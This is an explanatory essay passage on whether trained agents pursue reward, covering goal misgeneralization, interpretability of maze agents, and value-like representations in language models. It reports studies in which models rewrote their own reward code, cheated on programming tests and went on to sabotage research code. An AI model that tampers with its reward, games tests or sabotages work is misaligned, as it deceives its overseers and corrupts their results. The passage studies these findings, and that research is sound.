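In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that we should not expect an agent trained this way to seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the can-collecting robot earns a reward for each can, training will strengthen its tendency to notice cans, drive towards them and pick them up. Training will strengthen a tendency to think about the reward counter only if such thoughts helped to produce reward. A robot that had never tampered with its counter would not have been trained to do so. If it understood that tampering would change its future behaviour, it might even avoid tampering so that it would keep collecting cans, like the realistic agent that keeps its utility function.

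Experiments confirm that a trained agent can pursue something other than its reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but during training, going right had earned exactly the same reward.

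Turner and colleagues later examined the internal activity of a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and they could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by changing the activity in these channels. The network therefore contained something like a representation of a goal that influenced behaviour, but the representation was of a place rather than an expected return.

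One reply is that Turner's argument depends on the type of agent. It applies to policies that do not search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. A program that learns to predict its reward and then searches in this way does pursue reward, or at least its own prediction of it. A second reply is that training will favour policies that aim at reward if it includes situations in which doing so earns more than collecting cans. An agent that understands how its trainers score it could do well in all of these situations with a single strategy, whereas a policy made up of separate habits would need a new habit for each.

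The second reply matters more for language models, because they can read about how people train and score them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had not been trained on that task. So a model can, in rare cases, generalise from exploiting rewards to tampering with them.

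*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, tests more directly whether reward alone determines what an agent learns. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research code. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable still cheated, but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, but what the model generalised from it depended on how it had understood the task. This supports Turner's main point even for models that do exploit their rewards.

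### Value-like representations in language models

Researchers have also looked for value estimates inside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple decision problems as text, with the rewards of earlier choices in the prompt. The model's choices improved as the prompt included more results. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many simpler features, and found features that closely matched δ. Suppressing these features made the model choose worse and made its internal activity match the action values less closely.

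This kind of evidence can answer the charge of circularity, because the researchers set the rewards themselves, found a matching quantity inside the model, and changed it. Llama was trained to predict text, not to collect these rewards, so the result shows that a network can develop something like temporal-difference learning as a by-product. But the rewards belonged to a task in the prompt, so the value estimates may reveal little about Llama's own goals, just as the estimates a person uses to find the best move in a friend's chess game reveal little about what she wants for herself.

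*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences that do not come from a task in the prompt. It asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. The larger models had more consistent preferences, and a linear formula could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. The linear prediction shows that the network contains information about the utilities, but not that it uses this information to choose.

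Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an intervention that comes closer to testing whether value causes behaviour. The researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and added them while the model read about an activity it could choose. Patterns for positive emotions made the model more likely to prefer the activity, and patterns for negative ones made it less likely. Something like a judgement of how good an option is therefore influences the model's choices. To count as a value estimate in Bellman's sense, this judgement would also have to correctly reflect later consequences, for example by rising for a dull first step when the prompt reveals that the step leads to a good outcome.
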